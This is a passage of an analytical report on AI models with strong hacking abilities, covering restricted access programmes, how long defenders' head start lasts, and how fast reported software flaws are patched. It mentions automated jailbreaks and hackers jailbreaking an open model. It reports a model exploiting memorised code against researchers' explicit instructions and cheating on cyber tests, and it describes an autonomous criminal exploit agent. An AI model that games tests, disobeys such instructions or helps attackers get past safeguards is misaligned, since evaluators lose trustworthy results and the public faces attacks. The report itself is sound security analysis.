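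*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September. They include defence and law enforcement organisations, a kind of customer Anthropic is wary of. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber to its restricted models.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra, its strongest general model, much as Anthropic had handled Fable 5. It delayed the model in August because of the hacking ability it had seen in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got the full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI says on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it will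 widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through Daybreak.

Most customers received Fable 5 and Astra, but in each case the company held back one part of what the model can do. This costs a company less than withholding the whole model, but it also disadvantages defenders outside the programmes. Axios reports that many of these defenders had been running into frequent refusals from all the leading models.

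Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). Restricting access helps defenders only if the company includes them among the first users.

### Who was left out

Critics most often complain that Glasswing served those who needed help least. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon pointed out that the first group was mostly big US firms, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities had to wait. These organisations cannot match the salaries banks pay security staff, and security companies see little profit in building products for such small and varied customers.

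In May 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon proposed starting with large suppliers, naming Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as suitable members of a small coalition. They still accept that approach, but object that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for what came next. They want governments to pay for tools suited to particular kinds of workplace and for engineers who can install them. One American programme already spends over $40 million on automated tools that find and patch security flaws in hospitals.

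Anthropic replies that a fix in shared software reaches everyone who uses it. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a clinic gets the repair even if it has never heard of Glasswing. This is a good argument for browsers and operating systems that update themselves, and it is why choosing partners by their reach made sense, but it is weaker for equipment. Billions of devices use the security library wolfSSL, in which Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but every device maker still has to ship the new version. Software suppliers also can't correct a network that a hospital has set up badly.

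OpenAI has opened access more widely, approving 2,000 organisations and workspaces, about ten times the number of organisations in Glasswing after the June expansion. This overstates the difference in access, because Glasswing members got Anthropic's strongest model, while many Daybreak users do not get OpenAI's most permissive one. Verification also helps only those who apply. A utility with one part-time technician has to hear of the programme, secure its accounts well enough to qualify and then act on the results. The security requirements are reasonable, because an attacker who broke into a poorly secured account could use the model too, but they are hardest to meet for the organisations with the weakest security.

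Both companies have since moved towards the critics' position. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, giving priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff. It wants recipients to use it all within six months, which is quick for a public utility. OpenAI is also running a pilot with a body that shares information about attacks among thousands of American public organisations, including hospitals and schools. Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, after Fable 5 had been on public sale for much of the summer. The programme sends engineers to work on site with the people who protect power, water and transport systems.

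Smaller defenders can also benefit through the security firms they already pay. Both companies let approved firms build the models into their services. OpenAI set up a partner programme for this in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic was slower, and in October it accepted only services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and the customer receives finished work. By December it was also taking applications for defensive products that customers run themselves, provided those customers cannot give the model instructions or see its raw output.

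Another problem is that small open-source projects may get more reports than they can handle. Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic sent him 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Another six were real but minor.

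Anthropic now offers maintainers substantial help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) lists free recurring scans for critical projects and six free months of a paid subscription, and says that Anthropic agrees on a workable rate with a project before sending it a large batch of bug reports. But volunteers still have to sort the results of a free scan, so OpenAI's Patch the Planet looks better suited to them. Experts from the security firm Trail of Bits check each finding, and the firm helps write and test the fix before the maintainers decide whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* put the number of projects under review at 65 in November, a tiny fraction of those that need it.

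### Claims that outsiders cannot check

As with GPT-2, outsiders cannot fully test a developer's claims about a model it withholds. Ee and Kraprayoon note that only Anthropic and those it gave access could judge whether Mythos was the breakthrough it was said to be. The same problem arose in the autumn, when Anthropic reported that an unreleased research model had built working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. According to Root.cz's Czech article *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, the company had published the results itself and there was no sign that anyone had repeated the tests.

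Anthropic has offered some evidence that others can check. On 7 April it published cryptographic hashes of documents describing flaws it could not yet make public. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. This proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw then, but it does not show whether the model found the flaw unaided or how many attempts failed first.

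The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. These are serious checks by outside organisations with their own reputations to protect. But Anthropic decided who could test the model, so sceptics without access could not check the results for themselves.

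The totals are harder to confirm than the individual flaws. Anthropic said in October that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, based on a survey of some partners. It expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Outsiders cannot audit that estimate, but Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, used Anthropic's public records to try to audit its open-source work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that only 19.4% of the 37,966 vulnerabilities Anthropic counted appeared in its public ledger, and that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates.

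Some of this secrecy is unavoidable until the flaws are fixed. It should decrease a little from January 2027, when Anthropic will start disclosing serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. Outsiders will then learn sooner what the models found, but they will still have to rely on the company's account of how the models found it.

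## How long does a head start last?

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The value of that head start depends on how long it lasts, measured from the date defenders could first use the model to the earliest date attackers can use an equal capability, by any route.

Suppose defenders get a model on 1 March and its developer plans to release it to everyone on 1 May. A rival will release an equally capable model on 1 June, and someone else will publish an equally capable open-weight model on 1 September. The defenders' head start is two months. If the first developer waits until December, the head start grows only to three months, because attackers can use the rival's model from June. If the rival waits as well, the head start still ends in September, when attackers can use the open-weight model.

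### Five ways for attackers to catch up

The simplest way is to misuse the released model. Its safeguards are meant to prevent this, so an attacker needs a reliable way around them, known as a jailbreak. In February the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The block on Fable 5's cyber functions will hold only as long as it can resist methods like this one.

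A rival company may also release an equally capable model, and the first company can't control whether the rival's safeguards are weaker or stronger than its own. Or someone may publish the weights of such a model, in which case no safeguard is sure to last.

Distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, is slower and requires access to the stronger model. It is difficult when only a few dozen organisations can use that model, and much easier after a general release. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is so far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. One possible reason is that American models often refuse such work, which leaves little of it to copy. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, like Anthropic, sees hacking skill as growing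 out of programming skill, so a company that copied only ordinary programming skill would probably gain some hacking skill too.

Theft of the model's weights could end the head start at any time, perhaps before most defenders have the model. Delaying release doesn't prevent theft, because the weights are still stored on the developer's computers. The thief may also keep the theft secret, and defenders would still believe they were ahead.

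### GPT-5.5 arrived after sixteen days

The best early evidence about rivals comes from a simulated company network that AISI calls "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four separate sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per model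 are far too few to show which is better at it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

AISI did not report whether safeguards were active when Mythos Preview attacked the network, so the model's score is best treated as a measure of what it can do, which may differ from what it would do for a user. This difference matters more for GPT-5.5, which unvetted customers could use. OpenAI was already offering verified defenders models that refused fewer requests, so an ordinary customer asking for the same attack might not have got the same help.

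If GPT-5.5 counts as equally capable, the head start ended 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In that case, the water and healthcare organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had no head start, although they could have used GPT-5.5 themselves.

GPT-5.5 may not have been the full equal of Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that when it released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure the model. Two models can get the same score on a test that is too easy, even if one is better. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is also weak evidence about its ability, because its safeguards may have prevented one. Epoch AI describes sceptics who cited that safe launch, along with GPT-5.5 matching Mythos Preview on many tests, as reasons to think Anthropic had exaggerated.

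Anthropic's model also improved. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated networks. The second, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. The April version had got stuck in that network's ordinary office computers. The Decoder reported that the newer version finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts. So a rival could match the April model and still be behind what some defenders were using by then.

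### How far behind are open models?

AISI published its first estimate for open-weight models in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. By this measure, leading open models, all Chinese, trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

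The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The longer figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep following a long plan.

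Other measurements give a similar range. In May, Epoch AI put the general gap between open and closed models at four months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model.

| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
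| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

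Open models' average lag behind closed models in overall ability is a poor guide to their lag in hacking. The average also hides how uneven progress can be, since one closed model may bring a much larger improvement than the one before it. AISI says its July results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Did an equal appear on time?

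A lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April would put the first open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic had expected many other companies to build models of this class within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

The main candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, four months and one week after Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai at first held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Attackers therefore could not run their own copies immediately.

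Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read a visitor's files.

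Anthropic has an interest in stressing the dangers of open weights because it sells access to closed models. Z.ai, by contrast, has an interest in advertising its model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's own ExploitBench results put GLM-5.3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it tested. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 are better evidence because Epoch has neither interest.

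But on Epoch's own index of cyber ability, which combines results from several tests, GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted back from the August announcement, that gap reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counted back from Epoch's publication in mid-October, it reaches mid-March to mid-April, which would make GLM-5.3 close to a match for Mythos Preview.

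The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a broader test with 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them, completed three at least once and failed the other ten. To complete the three, it had to move between machines, build its own connections through the network and repair its scripts when they failed. Irregular had never seen an open-weight model do better. These results are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's on AISI's network, and by late November AISI had not listed a test of GLM-5.3 among its published work.

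The prediction therefore came true for one important skill, writing browser exploits. An open model about as good at this as Mythos Preview appeared in August, near the early end of the predicted range. Nobody had yet shown that an open model could match Mythos Preview at taking over a whole network. For exploit writing, Glasswing's launch partners had a head start of a little over four months from the announcement, plus their weeks of earlier use, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had about ten weeks. Holding back Fable 5 until Christmas would not have lengthened these head starts.

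### Equal scores and real attacks

A model that matches Mythos Preview on a test may still be more useful or less useful to an attacker. AISI's simulated networks have no security staff, few of the usual defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attack that succeeds there might fail on a well-run network because somebody notices it partway through. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. Many real organisations have networks like this, though large banks don't.

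A model can also score well by remembering code from its training. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on remembered code, either for an early clue or to confirm a flaw it had already found. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers forbade it. A real attacker could use a model's memory in this way against popular open-source software, but not against a company's private code. AISI said in July that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber tests.

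Attackers can get better results from a model by improving its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, chooses which code it looks at and checks its findings. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that scaffolding had made more difference in his company's tests than the choice of model. Semgrep had asked models to find places where a program fails to check whether a user may see the record they request. GLM-5.2, with only a simple prompt, slightly outscored Claude models working in Anthropic's own coding tool and cost about $0.17 per flaw found. But before GLM-5.3 came out, Dennison thought that no open model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit.

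To test how models perform when people do part of the work, the security company AISLE gave eight of them the function containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Each also gave a plausible account of how to exploit it. However, the models did not have to find the right function in the operating system, which is much of the work. They were also unreliable elsewhere. One missed a second flaw, in OpenBSD, and called the code robust. An attacker can make up for these limits by writing scaffolding that searches the code piece by piece and tests every suspected flaw, but must know how to write it.

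Paying for more attempts can also make up for some of a model's missing ability. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds in 20% needs eight attempts for the same chance. Open models can make extra attempts cheap. A full run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But repetition does not help a model that always gets stuck at the same step, and on a real network each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

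Attackers still need skill, but less of it. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two Chrome flaws and had it combine them into an exploit. This took eight hours of model time, $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. An expert will use those 20 minutes better than a novice, who may not know which flaws to combine or what to do after breaking in. GLM-5.2 could also help a novice after the break-in. The head of technology at the security company Armadin told Axios that it could find creative ways to move through a network, much as an elite human attacker would.

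Criminals turned to open models before those models fully matched the leading ones. By late June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. In August the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He was writing at the end of October, after a rush of critical flaws that some people called "Black October". The timing fits the predicted window, but defenders using AI could cause a surge in disclosed flaws as easily as attackers could. Lambert's best guess was that more people had joined the effort to patch the internet, and he took reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system was working.

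## How quickly are the discovered flaws being fixed?

Project Glasswing's launch partners had a little over four months before an open-weight model could write browser exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. That head start helps only if people use it to fix flaws and install the fixes. Some companies have fixed many flaws, and Microsoft alone has shipped more than 5,000 security fixes this year. The people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers, are much further behind. By November they had patched 629 of the 5,087 suspected flaws that Anthropic's programme had reported to them.

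### From a suspicion to a patch

Anthropic tracks its findings in open-source software on a public dashboard. Its scans produce candidates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that no one has checked yet. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead, and Anthropic sends those directly.

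By 22 May, Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 projects had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical. The firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (about nine in ten) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (about six in ten) as high or critical.

Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Of the 530 disclosed, 175 had been sent to maintainers unchecked, with their severity rated only by the model.

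Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in their 90 days. Some fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed their patches. And Anthropic's reports were adding to the work of already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably understates how long patching takes, because it covers only flaws that had already been patched and leaves out the slowest cases, which were still open.

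### 217 fixes or 629?

By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked. They had responded to 3,635 and patched 629 flaws.

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who has tried to audit Glasswing, uses a much lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". That number comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding separately. Anthropic's dashboard confirms the totals of 37,966 candidates and 7,349 ledger entries, but shows almost three times as many patches as Garrity's count.

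The ledger has shown fewer fixes than the dashboard from the start. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first dashboard total, 97 patches, to a security mailing list in May. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found only 27 fixes in the ledger nearly three weeks later.

| | May to June | Early September | 2 November |
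|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, pointed out the mismatch in September and wondered whether Anthropic had let an AI keep the ledger without enough review. The mismatch may instead come from Anthropic's normal publishing process. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches and withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, so an entry could easily change weeks after the patch came out.

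Outsiders can't fully check the figure of 629, but Garrity's other work suggests that 217 is too low. He has traced 442 CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic. An entry usually, but not always, appears when a fix does, so 442 is only an approximate count of patches. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a commercial interest in showing that other people's data is poor, but anyone can check Garrity's list because he publishes it.

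The press garbled some of the criticism. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Anthropic had reported "almost 13%" of the ledger's 5,276 valid entries to maintainers. Anthropic had reported 4,866, which is 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates. The magazine also put the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of the candidates, but they are nearly 0.6%.

Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker, because most of their rise, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, seems to be Anthropic correcting its own records. He takes the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But in Anthropic's ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding matches another of Anthropic's own findings. A flaw that was already publicly known counts as withdrawn, and only 419 entries were withdrawn, some for other reasons.

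Those duplicates still took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already sent many of them. In early October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. By November, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the total was 3,225.

Delay lets other people find the same flaws, as Garrity argues. He found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had already identified, according to Hackaday (2026).

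### Arrivals minus completions

According to VulnCheck's figures, Anthropic added 11,813 candidate flaws in the 55 days from 8 September to 2 November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes. The backlog therefore grew by 11,798, or about 215 a day. At that rate of fixing, clearing the existing queue would take nearly 380 years, even if Anthropic found no more flaws.

This calculation greatly overstates the failure. Most of the new candidates are unverified, and some will turn out to be false, trivial or duplicates. At least two thirds of the increase came in the last 25 days, since Anthropic had a little over 29,000 candidates on 8 October. Maintainers could hardly have patched flaws that nobody had reported to them yet. Fixes also appear in the ledger late. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208 over roughly the same period.

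Counting only the reports that maintainers received gives a fairer measure. Between 22 May and 2 November, those reports rose from 1,596 to 5,087 and patches rose from 97 to 629, or about 21 new reports and 3 new patches a day. The share of reports that had led to a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those need no patch, because the unchecked reports include false alarms.

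According to the dashboard, maintainers patched about three or four flaws a day both before and after early September, which doesn't support Garrity's claim that fixes "have stalled". But patching has not become much faster, and far more reports are coming in.

The flaws in the growing backlog existed before anyone looked for them, and every patch removes one, so the backlog does not in itself make software less safe. However, attackers with a similar model can find the flaws that remain unpatched. If the pace since May continued for another six months, maintainers would patch about 590 more flaws, while the backlog would grow by about 3,300 reports. Holding back a model for those six months would do little for open-source software as a whole, though it could help a great deal if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

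Most of the queue has not reached the maintainers. About 28,000 candidate flaws have been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported directly. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace so far. A similar calculation with November's figures gives more than four years. Anthropic could shorten that time by paying for more reviewers, but the maintainers would then receive reports even faster.

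### What curl did with 45 reports

Anthropic is short of reviewers, so in October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a check of 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. Testers found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or reported, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He especially liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm them at once.

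Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl was more mixed. On 5 November the service sent his project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, rating one of them medium and the rest low. The early count covered only 34 of them, and his team had yet to assess nine of those. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
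| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. In these reports, 80% of the claimed vulnerabilities were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% in other reports curl received this year. Part of the difference is that curl has raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

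Curl's early results are poor evidence against the claim that 94.2% of Anthropic's reviewed findings are real, although VulnCheck cites them as a reason to doubt it. No outside firm had checked the reports sent to curl. The 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will probably choose not to fix, so a project could receive a batch of entirely "valid" findings and still have very little to repair.

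Handling the reports took a lot of work. Stenberg filed them a few at a time over several days to ease the load on his team, and he found them far too long. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. When he described the results, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings remain this trivial.

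Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credited other AI tools with prompting between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. These earlier searches may be one reason why OSS Scanner found so little that was serious. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explained that the team brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw, and planned to fix 21 others in the same release. If a team that responsive needs weeks to deal with 45 reports, a project with one part-time maintainer could take months.

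### Companies that repair their own code

Microsoft is fixing flaws much faster than it did last year, when it fixed about 100 vulnerabilities a month. This October it fixed 1,407, 78 of them critical, according to Schell (2026) in *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*. Hackaday puts the November total at nearly 1,100 and credits AI tools for the increase. Other Glasswing members have sped up too. By May, Palo Alto Networks had put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

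In May, Anthropic also reported that business customers had used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's explanation, that the businesses were fixing their own code, is convincing, though the two groups of flaws may differ in difficulty. A business can have its engineers fix a flaw the day it finds it, whereas someone who reports a flaw to an open-source project may have to convince the maintainers that it is real and wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it.

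Microsoft may have a large backlog of its own, since a count of fixes does not show how many known flaws remain unfixed. Releasing fixes quickly can also cause new problems. Schell writes that Microsoft's September updates broke some companies' remote connections to their networks, and that the October update left some users unable to switch a Windows security feature on or off. Microsoft repaired both, but many administrators test updates before installing them because of such mistakes.

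### How long installation takes

How long fixes take to install varies greatly between types of machine. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* gives figures from Microsoft, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) has others from the credit-rating agency Moody's.

| Source of the data | What it covers | Typical time to patch |
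|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Windows workstations | About 2 weeks |
| Microsoft | Windows servers | More than a month |
| Microsoft | Linux servers and macOS applications | Can exceed 10 weeks |
| Microsoft | Network appliances | Can exceed a year |
| Moody's | Flaws that attackers are known to exploit | 87 days |
| Moody's | Other flaws | 107 days |

Moody's used data from February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it warns that repair times may have changed since. Some evidence suggests that organisations were already fixing flaws faster by then. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of the security company Synack took 38 days on average to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 the year before. But Synack's customers pay to have their systems tested, so they probably care more about security than most organisations.

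Figures on the age of unfixed flaws look much worse. The security company Detectify examined 1,293 customers and found that 86% to 97% of their open serious flaws, depending on the region, were more than 90 days old, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). A typical fix can still take far less than 90 days, because flaws that are fixed quickly drop out of the count. If a company fixes 99 flaws within a day and leaves one open for a year, its entire backlog is more than 90 days old on most days.

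Detectify found that consumer goods companies fixed 46.2% of their serious flaws within 90 days of detection, financial firms 30.6%, and public bodies only 8.3%. Its chief executive, Rickard Carlsson, described two obstacles in public bodies, neither of which better AI models would remove. The security team may know exactly what to change but find that another department owns the system, or that the system supports a service nobody can safely switch off.

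### How soon attacks follow

Attackers can be much faster. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting between July and September. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days.

Other counts give very different results. Cybernews cites a VulnCheck finding that attackers exploited 23.4% of the flaws it studied within a day of publication, but that the median time to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026) reports an average of 44 days for 2025 from another company, Flashpoint. The results depend heavily on which flaws a company includes, since a few old ones can add months to an average. All these figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. Three days is therefore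 a reasonable warning for a serious flaw that attackers want to use, but a misleading deadline for every patch.

Most defenders patch flaws of that kind too slowly. If attacks begin on the third day and the median Windows server is patched after more than a month, over half of the servers are unpatched when the attacks start and stay that way for about four weeks. In November the US government gave its agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using.

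AI further shortens the time attackers need to build an exploit. In May a security team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to watch for a critical fix to Drupal, which runs many websites. The team had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch appeared, although a person had to step in when the model got stuck. A team member estimates in SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

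Google found criminals doing something similar without the human help. Its threat researchers found a server left open to the internet, running a system they call exploit_agent. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the system ran around the clock, comparing popular website software before and after each security fix to identify what had changed. It then wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old version, without human approval. The server held data stolen from victims and records suggesting a particular interest in French media and education sites. Google's report, published in mid-November, calls this the first case its researchers have seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws with no human involved.

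Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports Google's observation that attacks by AI agents can produce heavy traffic and recognisable traces in their code, which may make them easier to detect. Many exploits written by language models also don't work. But an automated attacker can tolerate many failures if each attempt costs little and thousands of sites have not updated.

Repairs can also help attackers when a defender's AI tool finds the flaw. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

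Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence work, says people confuse the explosion in AI-driven discovery of flaws with an explosion in attacks, which "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI as a working part of an attack. Google's counts do suggest a smaller increase in attacks. It recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributes most of the growth to flaws that were already public.

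## Can the supply of software flaws run out?

Maintainers patch only a fraction of the flaws that AI models report to them, but each fix leaves attackers with one less flaw to use. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, maintainers could eventually fix nearly all of them, leaving little for an attacker with a powerful model to use. However, developers keep adding new code, and stronger models find flaws that weaker ones missed.

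### A simple model of depletion

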